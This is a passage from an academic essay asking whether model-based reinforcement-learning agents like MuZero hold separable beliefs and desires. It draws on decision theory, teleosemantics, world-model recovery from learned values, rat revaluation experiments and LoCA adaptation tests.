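Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 how much depends on that assumption. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between a bet that pays a dollar in the first case and a bet that pays a dollar in the second. If a dollar has the same worth in both cases, the trader must consider the two exchange rates equally likely. But the first bet pays 100 yen and the second pays 200, so if a yen has the same worth in both cases, the trader must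 consider the first rate twice as likely as the second. The trader's preferences are the same in both analyses, which differ only in the currency the analyst uses as the unit of value.

MuZero's designers avoided this problem by choosing the unit of reward themselves. A reward of 1 counts as 1 in every state, and we can look up the reward function, so we only have to infer the probabilities.

A result about the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker shows how much a fixed unit helps. Their framework gives each proposition a probability $P$ and a desirability $D$, including propositions about the agent's own acts. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If we set the scale so that a proposition that is bound to be true has desirability 0, we can replace $P$ and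 $D$ by

$$P'(X) = P(X)\,\big(1 + c\,D(X)\big), \qquad D'(X) = \frac{D(X)}{1 + c\,D(X)}$$

without changing the agent's preference between any two propositions, as long as $1 + c\,D(X)$ is always positive.

Suppose an agent considers a good result and a bad result equally likely, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. Setting $c = 0.5$ describes a second agent, for whom the good result is 75% likely with a desirability of 2/3, and the bad result is 25% likely with a desirability of −2. Although the second agent is more optimistic and minds the bad result three times as much as it likes the good one, both agents have the same preferences. This freedom to change probabilities and desirabilities together disappears only if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit.

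Fixing the desirabilities in advance also removes it. If $x$ is worth 10, $z$ is worth 0, and "$x$ or $z$" is worth 5, then $x$ and $z$ must be equally likely. But if $y$ is also worth 10, then "$x$ or $y$" is worth 10 whatever their probabilities are. Known values therefore determine the relative probability of two outcomes only when the outcomes differ in worth.

### States that describe and direct at once

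These results are about what an outsider can infer. An agent might still keep separate beliefs and desires internally, or it might have states that are neither.

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by what is at fault when they don't match the world. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. When a grocery list doesn't match what is in the bag, the list is wrong if it is an inventory of what someone has bought, but the bag is wrong if it is a shopping list. Millikan calls the inventory descriptive and the shopping list directive, and argues that many simple representations are both at once.

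When a hen finds food and calls her chicks, the call means both that there is food here and that the chicks should come and eat. It presumably leads straight to the behaviour, without the chicks forming a belief about the food, combining it with a desire to eat and working out what to do. Millikan considers states that both describe and direct in this way more primitive than beliefs and desires. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and a pure goal only by combining it with facts, so both require some ability to draw practical inferences.

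MuZero works a little like the chicks when it runs only one simulation and follows its policy network, because the latent state leads straight to a move. With a longer search, it compares the values of many imagined states before it acts. This is a simple practical inference, but it doesn't combine a fact with a goal, because the prediction function turns each latent state into a value before the comparison.

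However, calling these states both descriptive and directive may not tell us much. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations have both kinds of content, the core claims of teleosemantics imply that all representations do. The label would then apply even to an ordinary belief about the weather. But the difference in use that Millikan describes would remain. A person can combine the belief that it will rain with a wish to stay dry or a wish to water the garden, whereas MuZero's value predictions serve only the goal it was trained on.

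Ward sets dual states aside and argues that, to count as a representation, a purely directive state must contribute to a specific outcome and be able to do so through different behaviours. This excludes mere triggers like the motor neuron but includes the intention to get the last ingredient for dinner, which someone might carry out by going to the shop, asking a neighbour or looking in the garden.

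LeWorldModel's encoded goal picture passes this test. The system takes different actions toward the same picture from different starting positions, and it aims for a different result when the picture changes. MuZero has no comparable component. Its preference for winning comes from the rewards it was trained to predict and from the rule that favours actions with high values. A state it imagines three moves ahead isn't a goal, because MuZero searches again from the new position at each move and doesn't keep that state as a target.

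### States defined by a goal

It may be a mistake to look for separate beliefs and desires. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) starts with the goal and uses it to define the states, whereas reinforcement learning usually starts with a set of states and then attaches rewards to them.

In Amir and colleagues' framework, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. A goal is a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences, and a "telic" state is a class of distributions that are equally good for that goal. For example, a pedestrian who only wants to reach the park can treat six routes as one telic state. If the pedestrian also wants a coffee on the way, the routes split into two telic states, one for those that pass the café and one for those that don't. Amir and colleagues take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher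 of about the 7th century, who held that we group things under one concept because they serve the same purpose. They say that telic states needn't even approximate a true model of the environment.

The latent state that merged coffee and tea also groups outcomes in much the same way. On this view, we can't say which part of it is a belief and which is a desire, because a single grouping of experiences serves as both.

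But the framework still separates the two at a lower level. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent uses a fixed model of its environment to predict what experiences each policy would produce. The goal then ranks those predictions. The pedestrian can split the routes into two groups only by knowing which streets pass the café. Someone who had stored nothing except "a route to the park" couldn't do this. MuZero's training doesn't require it to keep any such information beneath its values.

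MuZero's latent states are therefore closer to beliefs than to desires, but they are most clearly about how good a situation is. If MuZero predicts a result of 0.6 and the games from that position average −0.8, training changes the prediction. In Anscombe's terms, this makes the prediction an inventory rather than a shopping list. It can be wrong about how good a situation is even if nothing in the agent represents what the situation would be. Whether the agent also has beliefs about what would happen depends on what else its values contain.

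### Recovering a world model from values

Values can contain a complete model of the environment if the agent has enough of them. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, study agents that learn separate values for several reward functions, which they call goals. Let $M(s',g)$ be the worth of arriving in state $s'$ under goal $g$, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. The value of an action is then the average over the states it might lead to:

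$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,M(s',g)$$

We can arrange the numbers $M(s',g)$ in a matrix $M$ with a row for each goal and a column for each state. For a given state and action, the equation becomes $MP = Q$, where $P$ lists the probabilities of the next states and $Q$ lists the action's values under the different goals. Reinforcement learning normally uses experience of the environment to find $Q$, but Letcher and colleagues start from $Q$ and solve for $P$.

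For option A, the original rewards alone can't rule out the model that puts $y$ in place of $x$. Now suppose the agent has also learned values for a second reward function, which still gives 10 for $x$ but gives nothing for $y$. Option A really leads to $x$ half the time, so the agent values it at 5 under this reward too. The wrong model implies a value of 0. With the outcomes in the order $x, y, z, w$ and a row for each goal, the system is

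$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 10 & 0 & 4\\ 10 & 0 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix} P = \begin{pmatrix} 5\\ 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the second row exposes the error. This works like adding a function to the test for value equivalence, except that we are now examining values the agent has already learned.

As with value equivalence, a third reward is needed to make the true probabilities the only solution. This reward is paid only for $w$, and the agent values A at 0 under it. In general, the values determine $P$ uniquely if $M$ has full rank, which here means that no state's column is a weighted sum of the other columns. With only the original reward, the columns for $x$ and $y$ are identical, so $M$ does not have full rank.

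Letcher and colleagues solve the equation with a method they call P-learning. It starts with a guess $P_0$ and repeatedly changes it to reduce the mismatch with the agent's values:

$$P_{n+1} = P_n - \alpha\,M^{\top}(MP_n - Q)$$

They prove that, for a small enough step size $\alpha$, this converges to

$$P_\infty = M^{+}Q + (I - M^{+}M)\,P_0$$

where $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$, a generalised inverse that exists even when $M$ has no ordinary one. The first term comes from the agent's values. The second is the part of the initial guess that the values can't correct, and it vanishes when $M$ has full rank.

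With only the original reward and an initial guess of 1/4 for each outcome, the method ends at about 0.20 for $x$, 0.20 for $y$, 0.25 for $z$ and 0.23 for $w$. These numbers give option A its value of 5, but they don't add up to 1. A variant of the method keeps the probabilities valid, but it can't distinguish $x$ from $y$ either. The two end up with equal probabilities only because they started with equal probabilities. If the initial guess had made $y$ more likely than $x$, the final model would have done so too.

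### How many rewards are enough?

When an action always leads to the same state, we can recover the agent's model by finding the state whose worth matches the action's value. Letcher and colleagues prove that a single goal is enough to do this for almost every reward function, because randomly drawn rewards almost never give two states the same worth.

Rewards that people design often give different states the same value. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, a state $d$ steps away is worth $\gamma^d$, so all states at the same distance have equal value. Chess has even more ties, because every position is worth −1, 0 or 1 under perfect play.

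The gaps between states also determine how much error the method can tolerate. If $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in worth between two states and there are $m$ actions, recovery is still exact when the errors in the agent's values are below

$$\frac{\Delta}{2(1+\gamma m)}$$

With a gap of 1, four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is about 0.11. No method can guarantee success once the errors reach half the gap.

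If actions can have random results, the general theorem requires at least as many goals as states. One suitable set has a goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 elsewhere. These goals identify the true probabilities for almost every policy, or for all but a few discount factors. If the analyst already knows which $N$ states an action could lead to, $N-1$ goals are typically enough, because the probabilities must add up to 1. This is why three rewards were enough for option A, which had four candidate outcomes.

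Letcher and colleagues prove that looking at the agent's values under many policies, or over shorter and longer horizons, cannot in general replace extra rewards. For any number of states from four upwards, there are environments where the values of all policies at all discount factors for a single reward function do not determine $P$. The values of an agent trained on a single game may therefore leave the probabilities undetermined, however much it plays.

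### World models recovered from trained agents

Letcher and colleagues tested the method on model-free agents in a version of Four Rooms with 68 open cells. They measured how well planning inside each recovered model worked for two unseen goals.

With ordinary deterministic moves, a single training goal was enough to recover the model without error, and plans made inside it were optimal. In a "windy" version, where the agent moved in the chosen direction half the time and at a right angle to it otherwise, four goals brought the plans to within about 1% of the best possible return. In a third version, four of the cells teleported the agent to a random place in the diagonally opposite room. With 20 goals, the plans came within about 0.1% of the best possible return, although the theorem guarantees success only with 68 goals.

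Letcher and colleagues made the problem easier in the two cases with the smallest numbers. In the deterministic version, they added random noise to the rewards, which removed the ties between states. In the windy version, they built into the method the fact that each move could end only in the current cell or one of its four neighbours, so it had to find 5 probabilities instead of 68.

Another experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agent learned to bring its fingertip to four positions, and its rewards never depended directly on joint velocity. Its value estimates were rather inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the recovered model was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at reaching a distant point, specified joint angles and specified joint velocities.

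This accuracy may come partly from the form of the recovered model, which predicts the next state by adding a learned change to the current one. An arm moves little in one time step, so even a model that predicts no movement could have a small error. But such a model would be useless for reaching a target velocity, so the values must have supplied a lot of information about how the arm moves. Across 42 network sizes, agents that performed better also yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error.

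In MountainCar, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to reach four positions and another to reach four velocities. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. This comparison doesn't show whether the agents learned the same slightly wrong model of the car's dynamics or the recovery method introduced the same errors twice.

### Agents that can reach many goals

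Sometimes we can work out what an agent believes without knowing its values. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently capable agent's choices can determine a model of its environment. They consider an agent that can observe the whole state of a finite environment and accepts multi-step goals. For every goal of up to $n$ steps, its probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability.

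The proof uses goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, the agent might have to commit itself to getting $x$ more than 40 times in 100 tries of option A, or to getting it at most 40 times. If the true chance is 1/2, a competent agent will choose "more than 40". When we raise the threshold to 60, it will choose "at most 60". The threshold at which its choice switches gives an estimate of the probability. Richens and colleagues show that the error of an estimate obtained in this way satisfies

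$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P = 0.5$ and the agent is perfect, goals of 51 steps are enough to estimate $P$ to within 0.1. For an agent that achieves half the best success rate, the same precision requires goals of 101 steps.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can choose optimally for all goals that concern only the next state while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. For instance, to pick the action most likely to lead to $x$, an agent needs to know only the order of the probabilities, not their sizes.

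In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. Yet the models recovered from them became more accurate on average as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't require near-perfect competence. It still depends on the agent having a variety of goals, and a MuZero network trained to win at chess has only one.

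### From recoverable to believed

Letcher and colleagues say that a model satisfying the Bellman equation is one possible subjective belief of the agent. Richens and colleagues are more cautious. They say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows what it contains.

We can sometimes recover a probability from a program's stored numbers even though the program doesn't represent it. Suppose a lookup table stores 5, 5 and 0 for option A, one number for each reward. We can solve the equations and recover an even chance of $x$ or $z$, but the program never solves them, and no part of it stands for that chance. If a recoverable probability were enough for belief, the table would have beliefs about $x$ as soon as someone entered the second and third numbers.

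Recovery at least tests whether the agent's values are consistent. If the table contained 5 and 7 for the first two rewards, subtracting one equation from the other would give $10\,p_y = -2$. Then $y$ would need a probability of −0.2, so no belief about option A could justify both numbers. If the values fit a single set of probabilities under many rewards, that is evidence that something keeps them consistent. It could be a world model inside the agent or the environment, which produced all the experience the values were trained on.

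To tell these apart, we could change the environment so that option A always leads to $x$. The correct values become 10, 10 and 0. An agent that computes its values from a belief about A could correct the first two together after learning of the change, whereas a table would have to relearn each number separately. We would let the agent experience the change under the first reward only and check whether its value for the second also rises. The training method must not update the second value directly, which rules out the one Letcher and colleagues used, because it reuses each experience to train the agent on other goals. A network could also show some of this effect because its values share weights, so a single success would be weak evidence.

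Richens and colleagues offer another way to find the agent's own model. If we assume that the agent chooses nearly optimally according to some model, even a mistaken one, the same algorithm recovers that model. But this assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which is what we wanted to find out.

The analyst also chooses the states that the columns of $M$ stand for in $MP = Q$, such as $x$ or a cell in Four Rooms. For a MuZero network trained on chess, we would have to decide that the columns are board positions, and there would be only one row, for winning. Chess moves have fixed results, so a single row could in principle identify the position that follows a move. But there are more than $10^{40}$ possible positions and all their values lie between −1 and 1, so some positions would differ in value by far less than the network's errors. Matching values to positions would be much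 easier, and might succeed, if we considered only the thirty or so positions that a legal move could produce, but then we would have supplied the rules of chess ourselves.

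## Does the agent change its choices when only the worth of an outcome changes?

Because a rat can't say what outcome it expects or how much it wants that outcome, psychologists change the outcome's value to the rat and watch whether it acts differently. The same method works on artificial agents, and it doesn't require deciding beforehand what their internal states stand for.

### The revaluation test

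*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes a typical experiment. In separate sessions, a rat learns that one lever delivers food pellets and another delivers sugar solution. The rat then eats pellets, without having to press a lever, until it is tired of them. Finally, it gets both levers together for the first time, and neither delivers anything. Rats typically press the sugar lever more.

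The rat has no chance to learn from experience that the pellet lever now brings something it doesn't want. If the rat had stored only a value for each lever, eating pellets from a dish would not have changed either value. A general loss of appetite would make it press both levers less. To prefer the sugar lever, the rat has to connect the pellet lever with pellets in particular, and pellets with their current worth. Passing the test therefore suggests that the rat represents the outcome apart from its worth.

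*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* credits the theory behind such tests to the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who hold that a goal-directed action combines knowledge of what the action causes with the value of that result. *Actions and Habits (2018)* turns this into two criteria. An action meets the desire criterion if it changes when the worth of its outcome changes. It meets the belief criterion if that change happens because of the connection between the action and the outcome. *Corticostriatal Intrusions* describes a further test, which weakens that connection by making the outcome more likely whatever the animal does. A rat that presses because pressing brings pellets should press less if pellets also arrive without pressing.

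A failure to adjust is harder to interpret. *Animal emotion* recounts an early study in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. When he later tested them hungry, they pressed no more than rats that were still well fed. Rats that had tasted the food while hungry did adjust their pressing. The rats that didn't adjust may have known what the lever delivered without knowing that hunger makes this food better.

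### Rats that had never needed salt

In one experiment, rats responded to an outcome's new value without having experienced that value (Robinson and Berridge, *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, 2013). Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube squirted salt solution three times as strong as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar solution and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

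Robinson and Berridge then gave 12 rats injections that produced a strong appetite for salt, which these rats had never had before. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt, and the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it on its first appearance. The salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them, so they could not have learned from experience that they would now like it. Their behaviour toward the other two levers did not change.

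In the model that Robinson and Berridge use to describe this, the pull of a cue depends on a learned value $r$ and a factor $\kappa$ for the current state of the brain, roughly as

$$\tilde V(s_t) = r_t + \log \kappa + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Normally $\kappa = 1$, so $\log\kappa = 0$ and the learned value is unchanged. A large $\kappa$ can turn a negative value positive. But a single $\kappa$ for all cues would also have made the third lever attractive. The boost has to apply to the salt lever alone, so the rat must have stored something that links this lever to salt. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats had a sensory memory of saltiness, separate from any memory of how good or bad it was.

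This meets only part of Dickinson and Balleine's standard. The salt arrived whatever the rat did, so the rat's approach to the lever doesn't show that it believed approaching would bring salt. Robinson and Berridge note that in some earlier studies, rats that had to act to get salt did not do so until they had tasted it in their new state.

MuZero has no counterpart to the hormones that made salt attractive. Its reward predictions change only when it trains on rewards it has received. A fair test must therefore let MuZero experience the new reward, as Balleine's second group of rats experienced the food while hungry, but not let it practise the earlier choices that lead to it.

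### A local change of reward

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues designed a test of this kind in *The LoCA Regret* (2020), where LoCA stands for "local change adaptation". The environment has two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. In the first phase, T1 gives a reward of 4, T2 gives 2 and everything else gives nothing. The agent trains until its predictions settle. In the second phase, the reward at T1 drops to 1, and the agent starts every episode near T1, behind a one-way passage, so it discovers the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment. In the third phase, it trains everywhere again. The researchers regularly pause this training, start the agent roughly in the middle and check whether it reaches T2 within a set time.

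With a discount factor of 0.97, an agent 12 steps from each end should value T1 at about 2.8 and T2 at about 1.4. After the cut, T1 is worth about 0.7 from the same position. An agent that works out where its moves lead should therefore head for T2 from the start of the third phase.

The LoCA regret measures how much further training the agent needs before it does so:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{i}(1-f_i)\,\Delta$$

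Here $f_i$ is the fraction of test runs that reach T2 at the $i$-th check, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between checks. If checks are 1,000 steps apart and an agent reaches T2 in none of the test runs at the first three checks and in all of them at every later check, its regret is 3,000.

Van Seijen and colleagues first tried simple programs on a grid of 25 by 4 cells. Some learned a model of the grid, and others learned only the values of actions.

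| Method | LoCA regret (thousands of steps) |
|---|---|
| Learned model, full replanning at every step | 0.00 |
| The same, with irrelevant information that makes the state space five times larger | 0.00 |
| Learned model, but updating only the current state's value | 1.72 |
| Sarsa (model-free) | 14.92 |
| Q-learning (model-free) | 39.52 |

Irrelevant information slowed the full planner's learning, but the planner still adapted at once. The third row shows that a good model isn't enough if the planning is weak.

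How far ahead the model predicts also matters. A multi-step model predicts where the agent will be several steps after an action, assuming it then behaves as usual. After the first phase, the agent usually walks to T1, so the model predicts progress toward T1 even when the first step leads away from it. Van Seijen and colleagues measured a regret of 1.68 thousand for a one-step model, 24.87 thousand for a two-step model and 34.77 thousand for a five-step model. When they trained the same programs on the second task without the earlier phases, the one with the five-step model learned fastest.

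### MuZero's result

Van Seijen and colleagues adapted Mountain Car, a task with an underpowered car, for MuZero. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom of the valley with the car almost at rest. Near the top, every action pushed the car right, so it could not escape T1.

MuZero's best regret was 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free program, on the same task. These figures can't be compared with those from the grid because the tasks differ. MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa, but it still needed new experience that an ideal planner would not need.

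The length of the task is a simpler explanation than the obvious one, that MuZero's latent states failed to represent the two ends properly. Van Seijen and colleagues put the task's horizon at about 80 to 120 steps, and MuZero ran 50 simulations per move. Each simulation adds one node, so the search could extend at most 50 steps ahead, and only if it followed a single line. From the middle it could not reach either end, so it had to rely on the value network, which had learned its values for the middle when T1 was worth 4. Doubling the simulations to 100 made little difference, but a tree with 100 nodes and several branches still rarely reaches that far.

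The result also depended on how much random noise the researchers mixed into the policy's probabilities at the root of the search. The regret was 2.24 thousand with 20% noise and 5.93 thousand with 10%. At 60% or more, MuZero no longer learned the right policy. More noise gives the agent more varied training data, so it could affect the model as well as the search, and we can't tell from the regret alone which of them improved.

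Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues argue in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) that the size of the regret is little evidence about planning beyond whether it is zero. In the third phase the agent can visit the whole environment again, so better exploration or a better encoding of observations can also reduce the regret. By the zero-regret standard, MuZero fails, and its lead over Sarsa is weak evidence that it plans.

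### Planners that reconstruct images also failed

Wan and colleagues use a simpler version of the test. They check the agent during the second phase, while its training is still confined to the area near T1, and start the checks from anywhere in the environment. An agent counts as adaptive if it does nearly as well as possible in both phases.

DreamerV2 and PlaNet, a related planner, were tested on a simulated arm with two targets. Both agents see the arm only in 64-by-64-pixel images, and they learn states that depict it by reconstructing those images. They learned the first task but did not adapt to the second. If MuZero had failed because its states depict nothing, these agents should have adapted.

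Wan and colleagues found the cause by mapping the rewards that DreamerV2's model predicted for different positions of the arm. Like many agents, DreamerV2 stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it. When they kept the whole buffer, the model continued to overestimate the reward at T1 because most of the stored examples still showed the old one. When they instead cleared the buffer after the reward changed and refilled it with experience from random behaviour, the model learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards elsewhere, because the buffer no longer contained examples of them.

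Changing how the agents store or model their experience solved much of this problem. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes (2023)*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues delete old examples only if they come from situations close to a new one. To judge closeness, they first train a network to place situations one action apart near each other. New examples near T1 then replace the outdated ones, while examples from elsewhere stay. This substantially improved adaptation in PlaNet and DreamerV2. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents (2024)*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup give their agent separate models, or separate parts of one model, for different regions. The agent updates only the model or part for the region where the reward has changed. It also adapted in harder versions of the test, with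 noisy rewards and with slippery ground near T1.

A planner can fail to adapt because of its memory or because its planning is weak, even if its latent states describe the world well. In a grid experiment, Wan and colleagues compared two programs with the same kind of one-step model. The program that updated the values of randomly chosen states adapted, while the one that updated only the value of its current state did not.

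Passing the LoCA test wouldn't settle the question either. Before the change, T1 is worth 4 and T2 is worth 2, so even an agent that groups outcomes purely by worth has to distinguish them. Once it learns that T1's worth has dropped to 1, it can replan correctly without representing anything else about T1. MuZero's training lets it merge outcomes only if they have equal worth, and LoCA's two outcomes never do. The rat experiment is better in this respect because its two foods can be about equally attractive before one loses its appeal.

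### A test that changes only the reward predictor

A cleaner test would start with two equally good outcomes and change nothing in the agent except its reward predictions. The choice between coffee and tea would work with one extra step. The left door leads to a room with coffee, the right door leads to a room with tea, and the agent gets its reward of 1 only when it drinks. After a MuZero-style agent has learned this, coffee becomes worthless.

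The researchers would freeze the encoder $h$ and the part of the dynamics function $g$ that computes the next latent state. They would retrain only the part of $g$ that predicts rewards, using experiences that begin inside the two rooms. Then they would put the agent back between the doors and have it search every path to the end without using the value network or the policy, both of which still reflect the old rewards. The task takes only two steps, so the search doesn't need an estimate of later rewards.

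If the latent states for the two rooms differ in a way the reward predictor can use, it can learn 0 for coffee and 1 for tea, and the agent will choose the right-hand door. If the rooms share a latent state, retraining the predictor cannot separate them. With equal numbers of examples from each room, the squared error is smallest when the predictor gives 0.5 for both, so the agent has no reason to prefer either door. The frozen dynamics could also contain an error that training never penalised. An agent whose model uses $y$ in place of $x$ would keep choosing option A if $x$ fell from 10 to 5, although A would then be worth 2.5 and option B is worth 4.

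The design has a complication, particularly for MuZero, because the latent states that $h$ computes from observations can lie far from those that $g$ predicts during planning, as de Vries and colleagues found. A predictor retrained on the first kind may therefore give wrong answers for the second. The agent would then assign no value to coffee it observes but still assign value to coffee when it plans.

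Researchers could run a second version to find out whether the imagined states contain the missing information. They would take recorded trips through both doors, compute the imagined states along them, and retrain the reward predictor on those states with the new rewards. Success would be weaker evidence, because an imagined state might encode only that the agent went left, and the predictor could learn that going left no longer leads to reward. To help rule this out, the researchers could add a second route to the coffee, retrain on trips by one route, and test whether the agent also avoids the other.

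Some planners come close to this arrangement by design. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues discuss Plan2Explore, which learns a world model without any task reward and then uses it to train policies for rewards it receives later. They consider Dreamer weaker evidence of knowledge that doesn't depend on reward, because its latent states learn to predict rewards as well as reconstruct images, so the reward may already have influenced what they contain. This concern is stronger for MuZero. If its states passed the test with coffee and tea, they would have kept a distinction that made no difference to its rewards.

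### Knowing where a route leads without planning it

An agent can pass a revaluation test without searching ahead at all. The successor representation is a table that records, for each state, how much time the agent can expect to spend in every other state if it follows its usual policy $\pi$. It counts later visits for less:

$$M^{\pi}(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1(s_t = s')\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big], \qquad V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{s'}M^{\pi}(s,s')\,r(s')$$

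The symbol $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the agent is in $s'$ at that step and 0 otherwise. As *Reward Bases* points out, an agent that has stored $M$ can compute correct new values for its policy as soon as it learns the new rewards.

Suppose one route runs from state 1 through state 3 to state 5, which has a reward of 10, and another runs from state 2 through state 4 to state 6, which has a reward of 1. Without discounting, the table records one expected visit to state 5 from state 1 and one to state 6 from state 2. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent multiplies the table by the new rewards and immediately prefers state 2. If instead states 3 and 4 swap exits, the table still has state 1 leading to state 5. An agent that then experiences only the second half of each route will keep preferring state 1, even though state 2 now leads to the larger reward. A planner with a one-step model would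 choose correctly in both cases, because it would follow the current connections from the start of each route.

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Momennejad, Russek and colleagues tested how people respond to changes in rewards and to changes in the connections between states. Participants first learned two routes through a series of pictures. They then saw only the later parts of the routes, with either the rewards or the connections swapped, and said which starting picture they preferred. They revised their preferences in both cases, but more after the change in rewards. An agent using only the successor representation would not have adjusted to the new connections, while a full planner would have handled both changes equally well. Momennejad and colleagues therefore suggest that people combine the two methods.

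A second experiment made it less likely that people just find new connections harder to learn than new rewards. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle, and in one condition a large new reward made it worth choosing a different exit halfway through. Only a reward had changed, but people adjusted about as poorly as they did to new connections. The successor representation predicts this because it stores where the old policy leads, and the old policy uses the other exit.

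For the same reason, an agent that relied on the successor representation would probably fail the LoCA test, even though that test also changes only a reward. By the end of the first phase, the agent's usual policy leads from the middle to T1, so its table contains hardly any visits to T2. It can work out immediately that T1 is now worth less, but it has little stored information about how to reach anything better. The two-lever test is easier for such an agent because the rat has already learned where each lever leads.

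An agent could therefore pass a simple revaluation test either by planning step by step or by using a stored table. Meinert and colleagues argue more generally that behaviour can provide evidence that an agent uses predictions about its actions, but cannot show how it represents or computes them. They say researchers have to inspect, remove or directly change the relevant components to find that out. They also describe the LoCA results as evidence that learning a model and searching with it are not enough for an agent to revise what has changed and keep the rest.

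The successor representation also separates how likely outcomes are from how good they are, while MuZero's value prediction combines the two. If each route ends in a single final state and there is no discounting, the entries of $M$ for the final states are the probabilities of reaching them, and $r$ gives their worth. Multiplying each probability by the corresponding worth and adding the results gives the expected utility, with the probabilities fixed by the agent's usual policy.

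Versions of the successor representation for larger environments can still merge equally good outcomes, as MuZero can. They replace the list of states with a set of features and store how much of each feature the agent can expect. Meinert and colleagues explain that such an agent can revalue its earlier policies immediately if the new reward is a weighted sum of those features. But if the agent learned its features from tasks in which coffee and tea were always worth the same, it may have only one feature for both, and then no weights would make it prefer the tea.

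## Are the agent's choices justified by decision theory?

An agent that can't tell coffee from tea still makes the best choice if the two drinks are worth the same. Decision theory is the usual basis for calling a choice rational, but its standard arguments assume things that MuZero may not have. Savage set out the best-known of these arguments in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

### What Savage's theory requires

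Savage's decision theory uses states, consequences and acts. Savage defined a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed" (quoted in Modica, 1991, *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*). A consequence is anything that could matter to the person, which Savage suggested calling a state of the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. For the walker, leaving the umbrella at home assigns "wet" to rain and "dry with free hands" to dry weather.

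Savage then places seven axioms on a person's preferences among acts. One axiom rules out cycles. Another requires that if two acts have the same result in certain states, that shared result doesn't affect the choice between them. A third requires the person to rank consequences in the same order whatever the state. Savage proves that if the preferences satisfy all seven, there is exactly one probability function $P$ over states, and one utility function $U$ apart from the choice of zero and unit, for which the person prefers act $f$ to act $g$ whenever

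$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(f(s)) > \sum_s P(s)\,U(g(s)).$$

MuZero's search has no states in Savage's sense. Its dynamics function is deterministic, so each action leads to one latent state whatever the world is like. In Savage's terms, every action is a constant act, meaning that it has the same consequence in every state. Preferences among constant acts show which consequences someone prefers but reveal no probabilities, just as a preference for wine over beer doesn't show how likely the drinker thinks rain is. If option A really has an even chance of leading to $x$ or $z$, that chance has to be part of the consequence itself. A stochastic model fits Savage's scheme better because its random draw can stand in for the state, but Voelcker and colleagues showed that training on value doesn't make the model's probabilities correct.

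Savage's proof also uses preferences over all functions from states to consequences. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that some of these functions represent acts nobody could perform, such as using a coin flip to control whether there is a nuclear attack. It favours Jeffrey and Bolker's framework, in which MuZero's value for a move could be the desirability of the proposition that MuZero makes that move. But the framework also requires a probability and a desirability for propositions like "the queen is lost", and MuZero outputs neither.

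### Small worlds

Savage knew that nobody has a complete description of the world. Taken literally, his theory has each person make a single decision, once and for all, about how to live. In practice, people reason about what he called small worlds, which ignore some of the distinctions between states. *Making decisions in large worlds* cites the two proverbs he used to explain the idea. You can always look before you leap in a small world, but a large world has some bridges you can't cross until you come to them.

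A consequence in a small world is itself a gamble when described in more detail. The walker who ends up "dry with free hands" may still catch a cold or meet a friend, and the utility of 10 is an average over such possibilities. Expected utility theory allows this because averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging in one. For example, three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 have an average utility of 1. If we merge the first two into a single outcome with a utility of 0.5 and a probability of 2/3, the average is still 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 2 = 1.

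The probabilities can go wrong even when the averages don't. Let $g$ and $f$ be two small-world consequences, with $g$ the better one on average, and suppose we infer a person's probability for an event $B$ from bets that pay $g$ if $B$ happens and $f$ otherwise. If we assume that $g$ is better than $f$ by the same amount everywhere, we will infer

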